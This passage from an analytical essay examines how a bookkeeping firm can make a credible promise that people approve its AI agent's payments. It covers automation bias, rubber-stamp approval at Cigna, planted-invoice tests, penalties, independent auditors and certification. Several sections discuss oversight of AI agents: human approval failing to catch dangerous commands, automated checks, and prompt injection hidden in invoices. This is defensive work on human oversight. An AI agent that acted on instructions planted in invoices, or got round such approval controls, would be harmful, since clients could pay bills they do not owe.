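Some exceptions are so broad that almost nothing would break the promise. The insurers promised to reduce prior authorization "as appropriate for the local market each plan serves", which lets each insurer decide how much to reduce it. An exception for "urgent cases" would weaken the bookkeeping firm's promise in the same way, because fraudulent invoices are often marked urgent. A rule that even urgent payments wait for approval is easier to check, and a second approver makes delays rare. If the firm can't delay certain payments, such as wages, it can list them and tell the client about each one on the same day.

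The White House commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force" (quoted in Morar and Trivedi, 2023, *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*). Nobody could know that end date in advance, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether it had passed. The insurers' promise on clinicians has a clear start, since it was "in effect now", but the insurers also described it as existing practice. Because outsiders had no reason to expect any change, they could not use one to tell whether insurers were keeping the promise.

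The definition of a breach should not depend on harm or intention. If the firm counts only incorrect payments as breaches, a year of correct but unapproved payments would not breach the limit, and the client would learn about the missing approvals only after losing money.

### Approval that exists only on paper

A company can meet every clause so far by having an employee click "approve" without looking. The best-documented allegation of this concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, in which an algorithm checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. According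 to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. No court has settled the facts. When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, they were still taking testimony, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

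One calculation does not depend on the disputed figure. According to ProPublica's documents, one doctor made 121,000 refusals in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours a day on nothing else for 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. An outsider who knows only how many decisions each approver made in a given period can work out the most time the approver could have spent on each, on average.

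Much of the dispute is about what a reviewer has to see. Cigna considers a few codes and a policy enough, while the patients expected a doctor to evaluate each claim individually. The wording of their health plans helped them, because it required a medical director to *make* the decision on medical necessity. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025, and wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. At this early stage, the judge was deciding whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether Cigna had done what they allege.

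The 2025 pledge promises less than those plans did. It requires a clinician to "review" refusals, which is easier for a company to claim than that a clinician made the decision, and it doesn't specify what the clinician must read. Cigna has signed the pledge, but it would not cover PXDX, because PXDX refused claims after treatment.

Patients cannot tell from insurers' progress reports or published refusal rates whether a doctor read their requests. In April 2026 the industry announced that it had cut prior authorizations by 11 percent, or 6.5 million, and described its work on clearer letters and on patients who change insurers. Neither that announcement nor the June presentation to regulators gave figures on clinicians' reviews. Carelon, which helps health plans carry out the pledge, marks the promise of medical review "Active today" in its *Progress report* (2026). Federal rules now require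 insurers to publish how often they refuse requests, and *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports rates from 2 to 25 percent. But insurers need not give reasons for refusals or separate them by type of service, according to Becker's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*. In a survey by the insurer Aetna, only 36 percent of doctors and other providers believed that insurers follow through on their promises (Axios, *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges*, 2026).

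### Why honest approvers stop looking

Human approval can become a formality even when a company wants it to work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Seven required the oversight to be "meaningful", but none of the seven defined the word precisely. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such rules require, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less oneself. People follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Studies have found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's work.

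Most of Green's examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify at the time. Checking an invoice against an order should be easier, but people also miss visible errors. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked for permission as it worked. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, including about 17 percent of those that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

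Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in what they showed. The testers also worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own at stake, so a clerk handling real money may well do better. The decline over a session is more worrying for the bookkeeping firm, because it suggests that a stricter threshold can make approval weaker. If lowering the limit from 500 dollars to 50 turns 20 approvals a day into 200, the clerk may read none of them properly.

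Green also warns that a human approver can become a scapegoat. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen the system. If the bookkeeping firm gives one clerk 200 invoices a day and she misses a forgery, the firm should be responsible for the breach under the terms of its promise.

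### Measuring whether anyone is looking

The time between opening an invoice and approving it is the easiest thing to measure. If a clerk approves 60 payments between 4:50 and 5:00 in the afternoon, she has spent at most ten seconds on each, on average. A monthly average can hide this, because one invoice left open during lunch offsets dozens of hurried ones. A checker should therefore look at the fastest approvals and at batches. Approval times can prove that a clerk approved an invoice without reviewing it, but not that she reviewed it carefully, because if a firm promised a minimum of 30 seconds, clerks would probably just wait 30 seconds.

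The share of proposals that the approver rejects is harder to interpret. Anthropic's users reject 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, which suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To tell the difference, somebody has to recheck a sample of the approved proposals. Suppose a clerk rejects two payments out of 1,000, and a recheck of the other 998 finds 18 more that she should have stopped, so she caught only two of 20 errors. A high rejection rate proves little either, because people often overrule algorithms wrongly, as Green found, and a clerk who needs to look busy can reject valid payments.

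Planted errors measure attention most directly. Somebody other than the clerk adds false invoices to her queue, such as a duplicate, a bill for goods that the shop never ordered, or a real supplier's invoice with a different account number. The payment system must block these even if she approves them. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command could run. The firm could learn a good deal from ten false invoices a quarter. A clerk who notices half of all errors has about a 1 percent chance of catching nine or more of the ten, while one who notices 95 percent has about a 90 percent chance. The errors have to be realistic, and some should come late in the day, when attention is worst. It is a benefit if the clerk reads more carefully because she knows that tests are coming.

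The firm could then add a sentence to its promise: "If our approvers catch fewer than nine of ten planted invoices in a quarter, we count that as a breach." Without a sentence like this, approvers could approve payments without checking them and never break the promise, since every payment would still have an approver's name and a time recorded beside it.

The approval screen can also make it harder for the clerk to skip reading the invoice. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The clerk might have to type the amount and the last four digits of the account number from the invoice before the screen shows what the agent proposes to pay. This would take a few seconds and, unlike a click, would leave evidence in the log that she had read the invoice.

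### When better software makes the wording obsolete

A precisely worded promise can become outdated. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and human testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. If similar software becomes available for invoices, a firm that has promised human approval may be stuck with a slow procedure that protects its clients less well than the software would. It would then have to keep a bad rule or break a public promise. A vaguer promise would have let it avoid that choice.

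The firm can avoid much of this by naming the outcome it wants, which is that no client pays a bill it does not owe, and by giving the limit a review date. An outcome alone would not be enough, because the shop would discover a failure only after losing money, and the firm could hand every decision to the agent without breaking its word. The draft therefore keeps human approval for 2027 and can state what would justify replacing it: by the review date, an automated check must have caught more of the same planted invoices than the clerk did. Until then the firm can use both, with the software checking first, so the clerk has fewer invoices to read and more time for each.

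Removing the clerk also carries risks. Simon Willison, a software developer who accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, points out that the automated check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in material it reads, such as an invoice. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the automated check switched on, though the testers had designed the attacks to defeat an older model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

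## Making a breach cost more than it gains

Clear wording lets a client shop recognise a breach, but the firm still needs a reason to avoid one. A firm that cares only about money will keep its limit only if:

gain from breaking the limit < chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose that dropping approvals would save the bookkeeping firm 30,000 dollars a year in clerks' time, and that exposure would cost it 200,000 dollars, mostly through lost clients. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars, so the firm gains by cheating and its promise is not credible. The promise becomes credible when the chance rises above 15 percent, the point at which the expected loss equals the savings. At 20 percent, for example, the expected loss is 40,000 dollars.

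The answer is the same over many years. If clients had a 5 percent chance of catching the firm each year, they would catch it in the twentieth year on average, after it had saved 600,000 dollars, compared with the fifth year and 150,000 dollars if the chance were 20 percent. An owner who plans to sell the firm before then has more reason to cheat, because the buyer would bear the loss.

Many owners would keep their word even if breaking it were more profitable. But a shop can't tell whether it is dealing with one of them, so it is safer if all owners profit more by keeping their word.

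The gain from a breach can also be much larger than a few clerks' wages, as when an important customer wants the limit gone, which happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The loss from being caught can be close to zero, as it was for most companies that missed their emissions targets, and better detection then changes little. But exposure would hurt the bookkeeping firm badly, and its problem is that exposure is unlikely.

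Planting false invoices makes a breach so likely to be detected that a small penalty is enough. Suppose the firm owes its clients 10,000 dollars for every quarter in which its approvers catch fewer than nine of ten planted invoices. If the approvers catch only half on average, the firm would miss the target nearly every quarter and owe almost 40,000 dollars a year, more than it could save by hurrying them. If they catch 95 percent on average, it would miss the target about one quarter in twelve and owe an average of about 3,400 dollars a year. With a penalty of 200,000 dollars a quarter, even this careful firm would owe about 69,000 dollars in an average year, so it would be foolish to make the promise.

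### Which costs make a promise informative

A firm's promise is evidence of its intentions if making it is worthwhile only for firms that mean to keep it. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that an AI developer cannot signal that it intends to behave ethically merely by saying so. One consideration Rosenstock lists is how hard it would be for a developer to send the same signal without behaving ethically.

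For the bookkeeping firm, suppose that clients' belief in the promise is worth 38,000 dollars a year in extra profit. A careful firm spends 30,000 of this on approvals and still has a 10 percent chance each year of an accidental breach. A cheating firm makes the same promise and drops the approvals. If exposure costs either firm 200,000 dollars, their average yearly results from promising are:

| | 5% chance of exposure | 20% chance of exposure |
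|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 7,000 gain | 4,000 gain |
| Cheating firm | 28,000 gain | 2,000 loss |

At 5 percent the promise is worth four times as much to the cheat as to the careful firm, so it gives a shop no reason to trust the firm making it. At 20 percent the cheat would do better not to make the promise, so a shop has reason to trust a firm that does. Spending 8,000 dollars to advertise "bookkeeping with a human touch" would not have this effect, because it would cost both firms the same.

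*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek developed these categories for relations between states, but they also fit a company's promise.

A company *ties its hands* when it commits itself to lose something later, but only if it breaks its word. The bookkeeping firm could do this by writing a refund for breaches into its client contracts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists public commitments to test AI models as an example of tied hands. Such commitments tie a company's hands only if somebody would notice a breach and make the company suffer for it, and nobody set up monitoring for the White House commitments.

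A company pays *sunk costs* at the outset and can't recover them, whatever it does afterwards. For example, the firm might pay 15,000 dollars for an outside review of its payment system before launch. Paying for the review separates careful firms from cheats only if careful firms expect to gain more from it. They may expect to keep their clients for ten years, while a cheat expects to lose them in three.

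*Instalment costs* come later, but the company owes them whether or not it keeps its word. For example, it could sign a three-year contract for yearly inspections at 6,000 dollars each, with no right to cancel. If the company could cancel, the inspections would be just another promise, and Quek notes that such instalments may need the support of tied hands.

*Reducible costs* are those a company pays at the outset and can recover by keeping its word. The company could deposit money that is returned at the end of the year if it hasn't breached its promise. It could also spend money now to make the promise cheaper to keep, much as a government can build bomb shelters to reduce the harm a war would do without improving its chance of victory. Suppose the company spends 20,000 dollars on a better approval screen that cuts the yearly cost of approvals from 30,000 dollars to 18,000. Cheating would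 then save it less, so a 9 percent chance of exposure would be enough to deter it, instead of 15 percent.

### Which signals people believe

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and one level of it (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). In the reducible version, for example, X had already paid the cost and would get it back only by carrying out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

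| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made the threat more believable only when they were reducible. Low costs of the other three kinds scored slightly below no cost, though these differences could easily be chance. High sunk costs and firmly tied hands both made the threat more believable. High instalment costs did not clearly do so, since their difference from no cost could be chance (p = 0.147). Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

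At high cost, a deposit and a penalty persuaded people about equally well, scoring 4.95 and 4.91. Reducible costs produced the bigger rise mainly because their no-cost version scored much lower, even though nothing was at stake in any of the no-cost versions. Differences in wording between the versions may account for part of the gap.

The experiments also measured whether people believed a threat, not whether it deserved belief. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of the people who read about a threat with no cost attached still found it credible. In an earlier experiment of Quek's, participants played for money and made the opposite mistake. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying it was evidence of resolve, but opponents who saw them pay were no more likely to give way.

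The same way of sorting costs works for companies, because it depends only on when the sender incurs them and on what condition, but the scores apply much less well. Country X threatened an action that everyone would have seen, whereas the bookkeeping firm promises to refrain from one that hardly anyone would see. If a 100,000-dollar penalty has only a 5 percent chance of applying, its expected cost to the firm is 5,000 dollars, and Quek's participants never had to make that kind of discount. Business clients reading actual contracts may also reason differently from survey participants reading about unnamed countries. The results still give the firm a reason to avoid token gestures, such as a 20-dollar credit for each breach, but nobody seems to have tested this with promises about AI.

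*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closer to an autonomy limit by examining how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It points out that a costly signal can fail if the gain from breaking the promise outgrows the penalty, or if the intentions behind the promise change, as they may when new people take charge.

If the bookkeeping firm triples its client base, dropping approvals might save it 90,000 dollars a year, and a 20 percent chance of losing 200,000 dollars would no longer deter it. A penalty set per client would grow with the firm. A new owner may also care less about the promise than the founder did, so a contract that binds any future owner is better assurance than the founder's reputation.

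### Refunds, deposits, insurance and locks

The simplest way for the firm to create a real loss is a refund clause. Suppose it has 200 client shops that each pay 1,000 dollars a month. If it refunds a month's fee only to the shop whose payment went out without approval, a breach costs it 1,000 dollars, far less than the 30,000 it saves. If it refunds half a month's fee to every shop after any breach, the cost is 100,000. Together with the 200,000 in lost business, that lowers the minimum chance of detection needed for the promise to hold from 15 percent to 10. A refund is probably also safer than a large fine, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the likely harm.

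A refund clause is worth no more than the firm can pay. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Air AI of misleading small businesses, in part with false refund guarantees. The proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but according to the FTC, the operators could not pay that much and will pay $50,000, about 0.3 percent of the judgment.

Money held by a third party avoids this problem. The bookkeeping firm could place 100,000 dollars with an escrow agent, a company that holds money until agreed conditions are met, and get it back at the end of 2027 if nobody has established a breach. If the money could otherwise have earned 5 percent a year, the deposit costs a careful firm about 5,000 dollars a year. A firm that cheated and had a 20 percent chance of being caught would expect to lose another 20,000 dollars. The agreement has to state who decides whether a breach has occurred,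 because a firm that decides for itself will be slow to find one. Any forfeited money should go to the clients, since a checker who could keep it would have a reason to report breaches that never happened.

The firm's insurer could also enforce the promise by covering losses from forged invoices only if a named employee had approved the payment. It would then examine the approval records whenever the firm made a claim, even if no client had suspected anything. This tests the promise only after a loss, so it would miss the many unapproved payments that are correct. Refusing a claim could also hurt the shop, because nobody else may be able to replace the stolen money. Under a better policy, the insurer would pay the shop first, then recover the money from the firm if the employee had not approved the payment.

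Finally, the firm can remove the agent's ability to act alone. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that make breaking a promise difficult or impossible, rather than merely expensive. If a client's bank holds every payment above 500 dollars, and every payment to a new account, until a named employee enters a code, the agent cannot send such a payment by mistake. A firm that wanted to cheat would first have to get that requirement removed.

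The lock is a strong guarantee if the bank needs the client's consent to remove it, but a weak one if the bookkeeping firm's own administrator can switch it off in a minute. Because the bank sees payments and not invoices, the lock would miss a large bill split into small payments unless it also limited the total for each payee. An employee could also enter her code without opening the invoice, or give the code to the agent. The lock therefore prevents unapproved payments better than it prevents careless approval, so the firm would still need planted invoices and a penalty to guard against carelessness.

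### Whether American law punishes a false promise

A company can face some of these losses without a contract, because misleading customers is already illegal. The FTC can act against deceptive business conduct under Section 5 of the FTC Act. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency has narrowed its work on AI since the Trump administration told it not to burden innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing service that could produce fake reviews, because a tool is not illegal merely because customers might misuse it. But the agency still pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI does.

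In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay a total of 930,000 dollars. They had sold an AI advertising service that supposedly used conversations picked up by people's smart devices. The agency alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as further evidence that the FTC will act when deceptive AI claims harm businesses as well as consumers, which matters to the bookkeeping firm's clients.

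The closest case to an autonomy limit is Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities. According to DLA Piper (2026), the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that its "AI software" would automate nearly all of a process that buyers had to do partly by hand. The bookkeeping firm would instead be overstating how much people did, but that seems deceptive too.

The FTC also acts on broken promises unrelated to AI. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several allegations, including that it broke its shipping promises.

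American law probably applies to false promises about limiting AI autonomy, though the FTC does not appear to have brought such a case. Much would depend on the wording. "A named employee approves every payment above 500 dollars" becomes false on the day approvals stop and stays false for as long as it remains on the firm's website, whereas "We intend to keep people in charge" is much harder to disprove.

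A firm that loosens its limit should also announce the change prominently. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that companies design to pursue aims their users would not expect. DiResta explains that a company could reduce its legal risk by disclosing those aims, but not if the disclosure is in fine print or deep in its terms of service. The proposal concerns the accuracy of what AI systems produce, so it would apply to payment approvals only by analogy.

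The FTC, however, probably does little to deter the bookkeeping firm. In a February 2026 article about Growth Cave, DLA Piper counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing that the agency had filed since April 2025. Getting money can also be slow. In the Cox case, DLA Piper notes, the FTC would otherwise have needed a final order from an administrative proceeding and then a second action in federal court. If the FTC has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of pursuing a firm of 25 people, a payment of $930,000 adds only $930 to the firm's expected annual loss. Clients who can sue under their own contracts are a more realistic threat.

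### What the European rules cover

The European Union has gone further, but only for environmental promises. *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) amends an older law on unfair commercial practices, and member states had to apply the new rules from 27 September 2026. Under the new Article 6(2)(d), a claim about future environmental performance can be misleading unless the company has made clear public commitments that others can verify. The company must set these out in a "detailed and realistic implementation plan" with measurable targets, dates and supporting elements such as a budget. An independent expert must verify the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to read the findings.

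Authorities apply the rule case by case, not as an automatic ban, and ask whether the claim is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The European Commission's non-binding *Questions & Answers* (2026) suggests verification every year or two, and again after a significant change. In *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*, Valk (2026) points out that the rule may cover even a company's "About us" page if it is aimed at consumers. Valk also thinks that limited assurance, a lighter form of audit, might well be enough for verification.

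The bookkeeping firm's promise falls outside this rule, because the directive defines an environmental claim as one about impact on the environment. Also, the directive protects consumers, and the firm's clients are businesses. The Commission notes that a separate law, Directive 2006/114/EC, covers some misleading conduct towards businesses, and that member states may extend the consumer rules to businesses.

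An insurer that promises the public that a person will decide every claim may face fewer requirements. European law already prohibited misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its "execution". The 2024 directive added "social characteristics", which according to its introduction can include ethical commitments such as animal welfare. Human decisions on insurance claims could plausibly count under either heading, though no court seems to have considered the question. If they do, the insurer would need to be able to produce evidence for its factual statements, but would not need a plan or an independent expert.

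A company can still adopt the environmental rule's requirements voluntarily. The bookkeeping firm could publish how many hours a week it sets aside for approvals, the most invoices it will give one clerk in a day, and the results of a yearly outside check. The hours and the invoice limit would be especially useful, because a client could see before anything went wrong that the firm had too few approvers for its workload.

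### When the risk of a penalty keeps firms silent

Every penalty so far also makes it riskier for an honest firm to promise anything. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, the careful firm earns 4,000 dollars a year from its promise when a breach costs 200,000. If a breach cost 400,000, the firm would earn nothing, because the expected cost of its accidental breaches would equal the benefit of the promise. At a million, it would lose 12,000 a year and would be better off making no promise. Its clients might still get the approvals, but they would have no assurance of them, and the firm could stop them at any time without breaking its word.

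Firms can also respond by promising less. After the dispute over Cigna's health plans, careful lawyers might well prefer to promise that a clinician will "review" refusals, rather than that a clinician will make the decision, though nothing shows that the lawsuit influenced the insurers' pledge. Emissions targets disappeared more often under stricter climate rules, which suggests that pressure can also make companies stop talking about their commitments. But those companies had already made a promise, so the finding doesn't show how many others decided against making one.

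If penalties deter only firms that never meant to keep the limit from promising it, clients lose nothing and can put more trust in the promises that remain. But a penalty large enough to deter cheats may also deter honest firms that occasionally make mistakes. For the bookkeeping firm, with a 20 percent chance of exposure, the loss has to be above 190,000 dollars to stop a cheat from making the promise, and below 400,000 dollars for the careful firm to profit from making it. A firm with more accidental breaches would have a narrower range, or none.

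The range widens if the penalty for a mistake is smaller than the penalty for concealment. The firm could pay 500 dollars to the affected shop for any breach it finds and reports within a week, and refund half a month's fee to every shop for any breach it hides or someone else discovers. An honest mistake would then cost very little, and the firm would have a reason to look for its own breaches. To stop a dishonest firm from reporting deliberate breaches as mistakes and paying only 500 dollars for each, the contract could require the full refund after the third report in a year.

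## Choosing who checks, and who pays them

A refund for hidden breaches deters the bookkeeping firm only if an outsider is likely to find them. Its clients can't find them, so the firm needs a checker. But a checker hired and paid by the firm has a reason to find nothing, because a firm that dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had this arrangement with their pollution auditors, and a group of economists measured how badly it worked.

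### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the state regulator. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

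Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, regardless of the results. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating 20 percent of the readings to test the auditors' accuracy. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

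Towards the end, the researchers had the colleges back-check some plants under the old rules, which showed how much ordinary auditors misreported. The auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but only 41 percent of the back-check readings were within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

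Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80 percent, to roughly five in every hundred readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the drop was not caused by better auditors. A checker's good reputation is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since the same firm may report honestly for one client and dishonestly for another.

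About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

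Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be penalised. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where a penalty was likely to follow.

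### Copying a court-ordered audit without a court

The bookkeeping firm can't expect the cheapest part of the Gujarat package to cut false passes by 80 percent on its own. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on one another. A generous flat fee achieves little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. Back-checks are weak if the auditor can win next year's business by being lenient, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

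There is suggestive evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else might explain the changes.

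A bigger difference is that the Gujarat audits were compulsory. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and the regulator had cut off about one plant in ten in the year before the study. Even so, around 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year. Nobody can force the bookkeeping firm to accept an auditor. It can cancel the checks as soon as they become awkward, and the experiment can't show how firms behave when they have that option.

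The firm can partly make up for the missing compulsion by contract. It could let its clients choose the checker, and it could pay the fee in advance and agree that cancelling a check counts as a breach. These are promises too, but they are much easier to enforce than the original one, because clients will notice if a report doesn't arrive, whereas they can't see that an approval was skipped.

In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted two parts of the package, random assignment and double-checking, for its environmental auditors, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. It is less certain that the effect will last, because the experiment ran for only two years and, as Duflo and colleagues point out, back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

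### What makes factory auditors report violations

In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives this as an example of how little a buyer may learn from an audit. It then examines what makes auditors report more, using nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out these audits to test whether suppliers followed the labour rules of the international brands they produced for.

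Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between suppliers could not explain the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| What differed | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited that supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
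| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |
| Team members had more formal education | No clear difference |

The 8 percent for who pays is much smaller than the 80 percent in Gujarat. The first number measures the count of violations and the second the share of false passes, but there is probably also a real difference. Even when a supplier paid, the audit was for a brand, which normally decided which factories to audit. In Gujarat, the plant both chose and paid the auditor. If that explains the gap, the bookkeeping firm can safely pay for its own checks as long as somebody else selects the checker.

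Nobody remeasured anything in the factory study, so it cannot show which reports were correct. A highly trained auditor may find problems that others miss, or may write down trivial ones. The result on training is still useful for choosing a checker, because buyers rarely ask about auditors' training. Managers at the brands told Short and colleagues in interviews that they chose an auditing company with care and then let it decide whom to send. The auditing companies mostly chose auditors by language and availability. Several said that sending the same person again made an audit quicker and therefore cheaper, but the saving isn't worthwhile if that person also reports less.

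### Certificates for systems and approvals for targets

A checker can be honest and well trained and still test something other than the promise. ISO 14001, for example, is an international standard for environmental management systems, meaning the policies, goals and plans with which a company manages its effects on the environment. Bell (1997), who helped negotiate the standard for the United States, explained in *The ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Standard* that it helps a company manage performance criteria set outside the standard. Two certified factories can therefore pollute very different amounts, yet Bell reported that some people were calling the standard a "green passport" signifying environmental excellence. A factory also chooses its own certifier, as Nemati (2019) notes, just as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

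Certification may still do some good. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel compared certified and uncertified factories in a sample of thousands across the United States. The standard had attracted companies that already performed better, and they improved further after adopting it. Earlier evaluations of voluntary programmes without outside verification had found no such benefit, and Toffel suggests that verification may explain the difference. The size and statistical significance of the effect varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance, so its direction is more trustworthy than any single figure.

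Other research is less encouraging. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with a management system and 50 without one for 12 years. It found no significant difference in how fast the two groups improved in any of six areas, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Preliminary research published by the US Environmental Protection Agency suggested that weaker performers may be using the standard to catch up, in which case a certificate would not identify the cleaner company. A bookkeeping client should read a management-system certificate as evidence that the firm has procedures, and ask separately whether anybody tested the payments.

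The Science Based Targets initiative, a body that assesses companies' climate targets, shows a similar gap between a promise and its delivery. Its approval means that a target is ambitious enough to fit climate science, not that the company has cut its emissions. Companies could also announce that they would set a target, and then had 24 months to submit one. In March 2024 the initiative marked more than 200 companies' commitments as removed because they had missed this deadline, which did not mean that their emissions had risen. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart lost their long-term net-zero commitments in this way but kept their approved nearer-term targets.

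The equivalent for the bookkeeping firm would be a lawyer's opinion that its limit is clearly worded. That opinion would be useful, but the lawyer would not have looked at any invoices.

### Certificates and tests for AI agents

Aircraft software, medical devices and cars all have standards that require structured testing before use. In June 2026 Tuan and Sanyal wrote that no comparable standard yet existed for AI agents in regulated businesses. There is an AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it sets requirements for a management system, so, like ISO 14001, it certifies how an organisation is run. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents' identity, security and ability to work together. The security organisation OWASP has listed ten risks from agents. Tuan and Sanyal complain that documents like these specify what to verify but not how to verify it.

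The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would be closer to what the bookkeeping firm needs, because it would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

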